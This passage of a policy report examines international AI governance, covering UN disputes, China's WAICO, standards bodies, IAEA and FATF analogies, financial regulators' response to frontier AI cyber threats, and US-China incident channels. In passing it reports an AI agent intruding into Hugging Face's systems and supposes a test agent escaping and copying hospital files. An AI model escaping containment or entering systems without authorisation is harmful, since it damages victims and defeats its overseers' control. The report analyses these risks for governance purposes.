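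Clément Delangue of Hugging Face made the most far-reaching proposal on disclosure. He suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Defenders would learn more from these than from a summary. But a trace can contain passwords and stolen files, so a public body could not simply post it for 193 governments to read.

The states disagreed about who should make the rules. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write them together within the UN, while Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to set its own controls and governments to hold talks by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.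 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, complained of a "petty us-versus-them clique" in technology and warned it could fragment technical standards, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a resolution, so a binding rule on testing has no prospect while Washington holds its current position. After the Council's 2025 debate on AI, the Stimson Center, a US think tank, complained more broadly that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 and that much of the UN's procedure dates from the era of telegrams.

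The US objection may be narrower than it sounds. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Kratsios opposed a regulator but urged governments to build their own expertise and share best practices with each other. He also cited American model testing and the vulnerability clearing house as achievements. A voluntary incident form or a common way of reporting test scores would not obviously conflict with his position.

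### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up a new body instead of waiting for the UN to build one. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based there. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty.

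Arab48 reports that the founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. They make up about 15% of the UN's membership. Among the founders named in news reports, only China has AI developers close to the frontier.

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement's stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. The organisation also promises to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. These aims leave room for safety standards but set none. They do not specify which abilities a developer should test or where a bank should report an attack.

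Supporters present WAICO as a correction to rules written by a few rich countries. President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and Kazakhstan's president expected it to become a leading institution. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. In the same speech, also covered in Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), he warned that AI could widen inequality if countries did not cooperate.

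The less friendly reading is that China wants to shape the rules in a forum it hosts. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which cites the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls the launch a push to influence technology governance outside the UN system. Poorer members may also come to depend on China to train their officials and supply their models. Fu Cong's complaint about cliques would then apply to Shanghai as well as to Washington. Both readings could be right, since China can want influence and still offer other countries something useful.

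China's clearest offer of help is training. Xi pledged 5,000 places in AI courses for developing countries over five years, or about eight places per country per year if spread evenly over roughly 130 countries. For a cybersecurity agency with a dozen staff, eight trained people would be a large gain, but only if the courses taught them to defend networks. China also promotes open-source AI, and countries that used its open-weight models would not risk losing access to them.

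WAICO would have trouble attracting secret warnings. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report new vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, and Western companies fear that state hackers see the reports. As an intergovernmental organisation, WAICO could negotiate legal immunity for its archives, but its servers and many of its staff would still be in Shanghai. A body hosted in Washington would face the same suspicion from the other side, especially after the order that cut off foreign users in June.

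### How ITU, ISO and IEC adopt a standard

ITU, founded in 1865, has 194 member states and about a thousand member companies, universities and other organisations. It publishes voluntary standards called recommendations. Technical recommendations can pass in about two months if nobody raises a serious objection during a four-week comment period. Companies can take part in the approval process.

A recommendation with policy or regulatory implications must follow a slower route. ITU first consults all its member states for at least three months, and 70% of those that reply must agree before the text can go forward. A single government can still block it at the meeting that follows. A test for dangerous cyber abilities would almost certainly count as having policy implications, so the United States, China or any other member present could block it.

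ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, some of which are government offices and some private associations. Each country has one vote in a committee. A full international standard needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Abstentions don't count. If 36 national bodies voted on an AI standard, ten votes against would defeat it even if the other 26 supported it. Neither the United States nor China could block it alone, but the European bodies could if at least ten of them voted against it.

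This rule makes ISO and IEC better hosts for a contested testing standard. Their AI subcommittee also has experience working across the rivalry between the US and China, since Chinese experts attend its meetings and an American body, ANSI, runs its secretariat.

Even when every state has an equal vote, those who can send experts to working groups have more influence, because these experts write most of the text before anyone votes. Suppose a standard takes three years, with two week-long meetings a year, and each trip costs $4,000. Sending one expert would cost $24,000 in travel, plus a good deal of paid time. A large AI company can easily afford to send five people, but a standards office in a poor country has hundreds of other committees to follow, on subjects from food safety to electrical plugs.

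Online meetings reduce the cost of taking part but do not supply the expertise. At ITU, a company normally pays 31,800 Swiss francs a year to join the standards work, while universities, small firms and companies from poorer countries pay much less. A fund would need about $480,000, at the same assumed price, to cover travel for 20 experts from developing countries to follow one AI standard from start to finish. That is 0.016% of the $3 billion Guterres has asked for.

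ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* proposes linking existing laboratories under a common protocol and adding capacity where it is missing, so that a test run in Nairobi would "carry the same weight in New York". Attending committees would help Nairobi's experts understand the protocol, but they would also need computers and models to practise on.

ISO is also slow, usually taking about three years to produce a standard. But the joint committee of ISO and IEC has a faster route, in which an approved outside organisation submits a finished specification for a vote. The Linux Foundation used it for SPDX, a format for listing a piece of software's components, which became an international standard in 2021. The network of AI safety institutes could write a specification on computing budgets and uncertainty, find an approved organisation to submit it, and let all the national bodies vote. That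 would combine the network's expertise with a membership wide enough to satisfy the WTO.

None of the three could handle secret threat intelligence, because they circulate drafts to every member so that members can object. This is a sensible way to write a standard, but handling an unpatched flaw this way would disclose it to every member. They can still standardise the format of warnings that others send.

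### The UN's directory of cyber contacts

The UN already has a channel for cyber emergencies, a global directory of contacts that opened in May 2024. Diplomats created it before the current AI models existed, through negotiations on how states should behave in cyberspace. Earlier in those negotiations, in 2015, a group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms, one of which asks states to encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and to share remedies.

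The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs runs a directory in which each state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. If an attack on Kenyan banks seems to come from servers in Brazil, officials in Nairobi can look up whom to call in Brasília. The office sends test messages to check that the contacts reply. More than 100 states had joined by 2025, many times the membership of any coalition.

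The directory contains names and addresses, not threat intelligence. States do not have to answer requests, and there is little public evidence that they have used the directory during real attacks. Countries that trust each other usually have faster channels. Australia, for example, would have little need for a UN list to find someone in Washington to ask about OpenAI's agent. The directory is more useful to two governments whose security teams have no regular contact.

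A bigger problem for AI incidents is that only governments can use the directory. When Hugging Face was trying to trace its intruder in July, the information it needed was in OpenAI's records, but neither company could have consulted the directory. A government could call on a company's behalf, but its contact in the other country would have to know whom to ask at the developer. Each state with a frontier developer could add that company's emergency contact to its own instructions without changing the directory.

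In July 2025 the temporary working group that created the directory agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which took over in 2026. It has an annual meeting of all states and smaller groups on particular problems and on training. The directory now has a permanent host, and states have a place to agree on what a warning about an AI agent should contain. But the Mechanism decides by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. A state can also object to a company or charity taking part in formal sessions, which is awkward because companies hold most of the evidence.

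### What an AI agency could copy from the nuclear one

Guterres and Altman have in mind a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's history suggests that setting up such a body would be slow. US president Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges most states to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, came into force only in 1970.

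Inspection depends first on consent. States without nuclear weapons promise in the treaty not to acquire them, and then sign agreements that let inspectors in. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology. No AI treaty contains such a promise, and governments have not agreed on what it would forbid. The advisory body did not rule out a stronger institution if the risks became more serious, but a new agency would have nothing to inspect until states accepted limits.

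The nuclear system also relies on material that is hard to make and possible to measure. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that it cannot rule out a state making a bomb. Operators declare what they have, and inspectors weigh samples, check seals and review camera footage to find discrepancies, such as a store that holds 90 kilograms when the records list 100.

Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted the files would find nothing missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. There is also no accepted equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium used in nuclear safeguards, because what a model can do depends on its tools and computing budget as well as its size.

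Advanced chips are more like plutonium than AI models are. Few countries control the supply chain, large data centres are hard to hide, and most of the computing power is in two countries. An agency could therefore count chips more easily than models. But it would still have to find out what the chips were used for, and an attacker needs far fewer of them to run a downloaded model than a developer needs to train one.

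The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept the inspections it imposes on other states, although they have volunteered some civilian sites. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect countries such as Kenya and Nepal but largely exempt the United States and China. This would defeat most of the purpose of inspections, since nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries.

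Even where inspection works, the IAEA can only report a violation. Its board refers serious cases to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. A UN white paper on AI governance recommends learning from the monitoring of nuclear energy, aviation and shipping, but cautions that AI systems are much more decentralised.

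Other parts of the IAEA would be easier to copy. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The convention needs no inspectors. An AI version could require a government to warn others when a developer on its territory reports that an agent has entered foreign systems. This would cover the Australian and Indian cases and is close to what Amodei asked the Security Council for.

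### Legitimacy and reach against speed and secrecy

The open bodies differ in how easily one state can stop them, and in whether they could hold a secret.

| Body | Who decides | Who can block | Secret warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 15 states, with nine votes needed | Any of the five permanent members | No standing channel |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states, by vote | No single state, but its resolutions on AI do not bind | No |
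| Global Mechanism | All UN members, by consensus | Any state | No, but its directory lists whom to call |
| ITU, on policy matters | Member states at the meeting | Any of them | No |
| ISO and IEC | National bodies on the committee | More than a quarter of votes | No |
| IAEA | A board of 35 states for most matters | No single state | Yes, for inspection data |

A body can admit all states as members without giving them all access to its data. The IAEA has about 180 member states, but they do not receive each other's reactor designs. IAEA staff hold the data under confidentiality rules and report their conclusions to the board. This protection is imperfect, since reports to the board leak to journalists fairly often. An AI registry could similarly have all states as members but let only a small technical staff see the raw reports.

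Developers would still need a reason to trust the staff. A state that wanted details of unpatched flaws might try to place an intelligence officer among them, and an open body would find it hard to refuse that state's nationals altogether. The registry could avoid holding such details by accepting incident reports only after the makers had patched any flaws involved. The reports would then come too late to help in the first days of an attack, but other developers could still learn from them what had gone wrong.

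Legitimacy matters most for rules that will affect countries with no frontier developer. If a coalition defines an AI incident as one that causes at least $1 billion in damage, an attack that stops every payment in Nepal might not count. Nepal could object at ISO, ITU or the UN General Assembly, and other small states would probably support it. The body's reach also matters, because an attacker can go through any country that has not received a warning.

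An open body can provide both advantages without doing the urgent or secret work. Specialists could draft a definition of incidents and a format for test results, and national bodies could then vote on them. When a patch came out, the UN could send the notice and plain instructions to every technical contact in its directory at once. States would have to approve this use of the directory in the Global Mechanism, where one objection would stop it.

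## Borrowing a design from finance and aviation

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international rules against money laundering. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. CNAS (2022), a US think tank, put FATF's staff at 65. Governments still hurry to change their laws when FATF threatens to list their country, because banks treat listed countries as risky.

In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a body for AI that would work in much the same way. The design doesn't need a treaty or the agreement of every UN member, but it depends on national supervisors with legal powers, which finance has and AI mostly lacks.

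### Trager's proposal

Trager sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development, because each country seems to think it has to stay ahead of the other. A standards body could start with a less formal agreement. FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration, and Trager thinks governments could set up an AI body within months. Its members would agree on public standards and write them into national law. The body would then certify the countries that meet the standards and name those that don't.

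The standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require developers to undergo outside monitoring and safety tests. They could also allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop the work. The body would have to revise its rules quickly after new incidents, as FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

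To find out whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents, for example, reviewers could read its laws and executive orders. No international inspector would visit a developer, so the review would be cheap and developers would not have to show their secrets to foreigners. But reading the laws alone would have missed the main problem in July 2026, when California had a reporting law in force and its officials decided that it did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Reviewers would also have to ask which recent incidents had led to a report.

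Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries to comply. Members could refuse AI products whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print advanced chips, Germany its optical equipment and South Korea its memory systems.

Countries that complied would get access to advanced models, computing power and trade deals, according to a Bulgarian summary of the article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. Companies that rent out computing power would look for violations on their own systems and report them, as banks report suspicious payments. If every member imposed the same duty, a provider would have less reason to fear losing customers to a rival with looser checks.

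Banks' experience suggests that companies could send too many needless reports. US banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, partly because missing a real case can cost a firm far more than sending a needless report. Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 large AI jobs a year, of which 10 break the rules. If its screening catches 90% of the violations but also flags 1% of the legitimate jobs, it will send about 1,009 reports, only nine of them about real violations. Someone with technical skill and legal powers would have to sort them.

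Because the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, Trager would give both a permanent seat in a core group that decides by consensus. Neither would be exempt from the rules. These conditions may conflict, because a country that can block any decision can block its own listing. FATF has had this problem with Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023. Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia failed over the next two years. An AI body could bar countries from voting on their own cases, though the United States and China might then refuse to join.

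Trager would start without the United States and China if necessary, since their companies would still want customers and supplies in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf states. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest using the same pressure, by making access to middle powers' combined markets depend on independent audits and tests before release. They count more than 30 political leaders who have endorsed closer coordination and an international AI agency. But endorsing a proposal is much easier for a government than banning imports, so these endorsements are weak evidence that governments would impose the ban. Trager also concedes that the body could not stop secret state programmes unless somebody tracked chips and inspected sites.

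### The 2023 certification scheme

Trager had worked out much of the detail three years earlier in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave each state to regulate companies. The organization would not cover military or intelligence systems.

In one version, a country could earn a certificate only if its law required licences for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, for the companies that train such models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. These figures, from 2023, were only examples, and the training threshold quickly became outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53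 applies above 10²⁶, a hundred times the 2023 figure.

Sanctions are costly to impose, so countries often prefer to leave them to others. To address this, the scheme would let a state keep its certificate only if its law banned imports that contain AI from uncertified countries. The ban would then apply automatically, and a government would have to change its law to avoid it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this stronger version would be harder to launch and could unravel if a few large markets left.

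The ban could also hurt countries that had broken no rules. Suppose Kenya has a certificate and the United States does not. A company in Nairobi that sells accounting software built on an American model could not export it to any certified country, because its supply chain runs through the United States. The company would have to rebuild the software on another model, perhaps a weaker one. Most of the best models are American, so a dispute between rich countries could hurt exporters in poor ones. A long notice period and an exemption for products that use only low-risk models would both help.

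The scheme also offers poorer countries some help. A state without a technical regulator could ask the organisation to check its companies and would then only have to enforce the results. This would suit a country with only two or three AI developers, where a national testing institute would be hard to justify.

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of research on treaties, by Steven Hoffman and others, as evidence that trade pressure works. The review found that most kinds of treaty had failed to achieve their aims, but that treaties on trade and finance had consistently succeeded. However, those treaties were about trade and finance themselves, while the proposed scheme is a safety agreement that uses trade as a punishment. The review also found that enforcement mechanisms might improve treaties in other fields, which supports the scheme more directly but less strongly.

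### Three systems that review governments

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that people who propose institutional models for AI seldom examine them in detail. Three of these models bear closely on the proposals of 2026: FATF; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that Trager also takes as a model; and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes rules for banks.

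| | FATF | ICAO | Basel Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | G7 declaration, 1989 | Treaty, 1944 | Decision by central bank governors, 1974 |
| What reviewers check | Laws against money laundering, and their results | Government oversight of aviation | National banking rules |
| What it publishes | Ratings and two lists | Compliance levels | Grades |
| Who can punish a country's firms | Foreign banks and their supervisors | Foreign aviation regulators | Nobody directly |

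### Money laundering: lists that banks act on

FATF's reviewers, who come mostly from other countries' governments, compare a country's laws with 40 recommendations. They then visit the country and judge how well it achieves 11 outcomes, such as convicting money launderers. A country with serious gaps goes on a grey list and agrees to a plan to fix them. The worst cases go on a black list, which in February 2026 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026).

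Governments then pass the lists on to their own firms. For example, the Government of Bermuda's *AML/ATF Ministerial Advisory 2/2026* (2026) tells all financial institutions there to consider FATF's assessments and take appropriate action. Many banks go further than they have to and stop doing business in blacklisted countries, because a bank that mishandles a risky client can face a fine of billions of dollars or lose the relationships it needs to make dollar payments.

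In 2021 Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists writing for the IMF, estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. This shows how strong the pressure is, but not that it reduces money laundering. FATF did report in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into their laws and institutions, up from 36% in 2012.

Results have lagged behind the laws. FATF's (2025) ratings table gives Albania one of the top two grades on 37 of the 40 recommendations, but on only two of the 11 outcomes. The outcome grades date from 2018 and the legal grades from 2023, so Albania's enforcement may have improved since. FATF also considers enforcement when it lists a country. It grey-listed the Cayman Islands in February 2021, when they had completed all but three of 63 recommended actions. The remaining three concerned how well the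 laws worked in practice, according to Cayman News Service's *Cayman on FATF ‘grey list’ over AML compliance* (2021).

Weaker countries feel most of this pressure. FATF grey-listed Kenya in February 2024 and Nepal a year later, but it has never listed the United States. Bullough writes in *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy* that the United States has broken its promise to make shell companies more transparent. FATF is due to assess the United States, which will be a useful test of whether a similar body could criticise Washington over AI. FATF recognised part of the problem in 2024, when it agreed to prioritise richer countries and larger financial centres in its next round of listings.

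FATF's rules have also helped a government watch its own citizens. Brookings' *Russia's Financial Police State* describes how an effort to fight financial crime ended up strengthening the Russian state's surveillance of private transactions. A duty on cloud companies to monitor their customers could be misused in the same way. The AI standard would have to limit what the companies look for, and reviewers would have to treat monitoring political opponents as a violation.

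### Aviation: audits that can ground an airline

ICAO audits how well its 193 member states oversee their airlines, airports and aircraft, and publishes the results. It cannot stop a flight, so national regulators do that. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks foreign governments against ICAO's standards and can keep their airlines out of the United States. Its reviewers check practice as well as law, and the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Assessor’s Checklist* (2025) calls for evidence of licences and approvals a government has completed.

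India's cabinet responded quickly to this pressure, approving 75 more full-time safety inspectors after a poor FAA assessment in September 2013. The FAA still downgraded the country's safety rating in January 2014, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States, and restored it 14 months later. Seventy-five more inspectors are a measurable gain in a regulator's capacity, though nobody can say how many accidents they prevented. An AI body could ask for similar evidence, such as how many people in each country can test a model.

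An audit of governments can miss a dangerous aircraft. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 Max after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and many foreign regulators relied on the FAA's judgement. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* blames the crashes on pressure to catch up with Airbus, which led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. Trager's body could similarly certify a country because its law requires safety tests, even though a developer there, racing a competitor, had concealed a bad result.

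Foreign regulators also have more control over aircraft than they would over models. When a Russian airliner crashed after leaving the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015, Britain stopped flights between the resort and the UK. It could do this because aircraft have to land at airports. Open-weight models don't pass through a similar checkpoint, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

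### Banking: voluntary rules that become law

The Basel Committee brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its rules have no legal force until its members write them into national law, and it publishes grades for how faithfully each member has done so. Of the three systems, the Basel system is closest to OpenAI's September plan, under which each government would decide how to use common standards.

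After the financial crisis of 2008, the committee asked banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The largest international banks raised their highest-quality capital from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in mid-2011 to about 13% a decade later. Investors also wanted safer banks after the crisis, so the rules were not the only cause of the increase, but they gave every supervisor the same minimum to require.

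The grades themselves have less effect. In 2014 the committee found the EU "materially non-compliant" with the committee's capital rules, and no penalty followed. The rules also take years to reach national law, which would be far too slow for AI. Members agreed on the last parts of the post-crisis package in December 2017 and eventually scheduled them for January 2023, but both the United States and the EU missed that date.

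An earlier version of the rules let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. British supervisors approved Northern Rock's models in June 2007. The approval reduced the capital the bank had to hold, and it announced a higher dividend. In September it needed emergency support from the Bank of England because it could no longer borrow in the markets, a danger that the capital rules barely measured. An AI standard could fail in both ways, by relying on developers' own tests and by testing for the wrong danger.

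### What finance has done about AI threats

Financial authorities began to act within weeks of the Mythos announcement, partly because they already had bodies where they could meet. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions and reaches about 70 more through regional groups. Anthropic briefed the FSB on Mythos in May 2026. The G7 finance ministers made a commitment on AI threats the same month, and Hong Kong, Singapore and Japan have set up task forces.

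Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers in late August, before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. His letter asks governments to support the safe release and deployment of AI models "as a priority" (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Bailey wrote that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*).

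FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats* reports that, according to the letter, many countries lack procedures for managing the release of powerful models. A bank can strengthen its own defences, but it can't stop a developer from releasing a model that helps its attackers. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interprets the letter as a call for authorities to ensure that developers have adequate testing, security and release procedures before a highly capable model is widely available. If central banks also asked for such tests, they would add some political weight to a request that has so far come mainly from scientists and AI companies.

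Bailey also asked banks and their technology suppliers to prepare for attacks that succeed. Banks will have to patch faster, but a poorly tested patch can itself take down a payment system. A supervisor who demands a patch within a day should therefore also ask how the bank would undo it.

FATF has also studied AI, but more narrowly. Swain (2026) describes FATF's recent survey of how AI and deepfakes could help people launder money or finance terrorism. The organization would be poorly suited to host tests of whether a model can break into a network.

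### Could it grow beyond finance?

The FSB is considering what it can do within its mandate and expertise, which do not extend to licensing AI developers. Its influence depends on national supervisors. Because a bank needs a licence to operate, its supervisor can demand records, order it to fix problems and, as a last resort, close it. When the ECB wanted to discuss Mythos in May, it could summon the banks. Most countries do not require AI developers to hold a comparable licence.

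The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act gives financial supervisors some power over technology companies. They can inspect suppliers that banks rely on heavily and fine those that refuse to cooperate. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If enough banks came to depend on one developer's model, the supervisors could probably add that developer to the list. They would then examine whether its service was secure and reliable for banks, but not whether the model could help a criminal attack a hospital.

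Cryptocurrency is the best available test of whether such a system can spread to a software industry that had few supervisors. FATF extended its recommendations to cryptocurrency businesses in 2018 and 2019. Shlomit Wagman, who helped shape the framework and used to chair FATF's risk group, writes in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (*Fortune*, 2026) that more than 120 countries have now adopted it. But FATF found in 2024 that 97 of the 130 jurisdictions it had assessed were at best partially compliant. Albania's grade for new technologies was a step lower in 2023 than in 2018, probably because the rule had become more demanding. Countries can apparently adopt a rule for a new industry in a few years but take longer to find people who can enforce it.

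Wagman wants to apply FATF's approach to AI, while admitting that it is "far from perfect". Expert panels from the public and private sectors would assess companies as well as states, and would judge results instead of technical procedures that may soon be out of date. Reviewing companies would help where a country has no regulator. But developers would have to show their work to an international panel, which would lose one of the advantages of Trager's plan.

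A national regulator is the more direct remedy. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a US agency, modelled on the FAA, that could block releases and fine developers a share of their revenue. Such an agency would give Trager's body something to certify, since the 2023 scheme assumed that the leading AI countries would already have begun to regulate developers. The US Congress has yet to pass a law to do so.

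Finance can still help before then. US Treasury officials already discuss financial stability and misuse by malicious actors with Chinese economic planners, and The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) suggests adding loss of control to the agenda. Banks are also large customers for AI services, and their supervisors could tell them to buy only from developers that publish test results in a common format. This would not require a new regulator. A small bank could not demand this alone, but a developer would find it hard to refuse the banks of 24 jurisdictions at once.

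Outside finance, Trager's body could start by asking each government which office can demand a developer's records after an incident, and how often it has done so. The EU could name its AI Office, and the United States could name some state officials. CAISI, however, has access to unreleased models only because developers agree to share them.

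## Getting rival states to agree

Trager's design would give the United States and China permanent seats. So far the two governments have agreed only on a dialogue about AI, a channel for warning each other of incidents, and some statements about human control. They describe several of these agreements differently, and both are still racing to build better models.

### What the United States and China have agreed

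In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). China had not said this before. The two leaders agreed on this even though Xi criticised US controls on technology exports at the same meeting.

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold formal talks on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' summaries of the visit and called the outcome a "mutually useful ambiguity", because Washington emphasized deals while Beijing emphasized a doctrine.

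The talks became more specific on 20 September, when US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Six days later both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel, and they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The table shows where their accounts differ.

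| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the September dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on AI |
| Setting of the first talks | A new mechanism for common goals and threats | Part of the regular trade consultations |
| Limits on AI, September | Leave things as they are, which is also China's position | Keep AI under human control |
| Military decisions, Shenzhen | Humans must always be involved | Not mentioned |
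| Regulation, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails", without details | Closer communication on safety risks |

The White House says the US and Chinese leaders agreed to use the term "SI" instead of "AI", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used only "AI" when announcing the same deal. The setting of the talks could matter more than the name, because a tariff dispute might interrupt them. China's commerce ministry placed the first round under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

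Accounts of what was agreed in Shenzhen differ. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that AI makes, but that no written statement included this. China's summary, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only Xi's general request that AI stay under human control. Bessent also described the agreement in two ways in the same interview, as covering "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small raid would violate the first version but might be allowed under the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

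It was also unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By 17 November, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the talks planned for November took place.

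Even so, the channel could prevent a serious mistake. Suppose an agent that a Chinese company is testing escapes and starts copying files from hospitals in Ohio. US investigators would see Chinese addresses and might well conclude that the Chinese state was attacking. If Beijing sent the addresses and times and confirmed that the company had stopped the agent, the hospitals could check their logs and Washington would have a reason to wait. But Beijing could send that message only after the company had noticed the escape, and OpenAI did not notice one until six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, expects the channel's usefulness to depend on who staffs it and how much priority each government gives it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*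 (2026).

### The race for advantage

The United States and China each have reason to fear that safety work will slow them down or help the other catch up. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump would accept "reasonable" rules only if they did not destroy trillions of dollars in value. He also ruled out sharing AI advances with China while the United States is so far ahead, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Bessent argues that American labs must keep their lead because they provide the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models.

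These objections are strong against a joint slowdown, fairly strong against a compulsory review that delays every release, and much weaker against sharing warnings. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of accidents that might set off a nuclear war. Both kept building warheads, and neither had to show the other its designs. Bessent made a similar distinction after Shenzhen, saying that keeping a person involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition.

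If Beijing reports that an agent has escaped from a well-guarded test, Washington learns that a Chinese developer has a model capable of escaping one. But the notice could leave out the model's name and training and still give the victim what it needs in the first hours, mainly times, addresses and whether the agent is still running.

The pace of AI development is also less fixed than governments suggest. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. A company's description of its own restraint is weak evidence, but a developer that slows down voluntarily has at least judged the delay bearable.

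### Chips and copied models

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the AI talks with China, so Chinese negotiators are discussing safety with a department that helped restrict their access to computing power.

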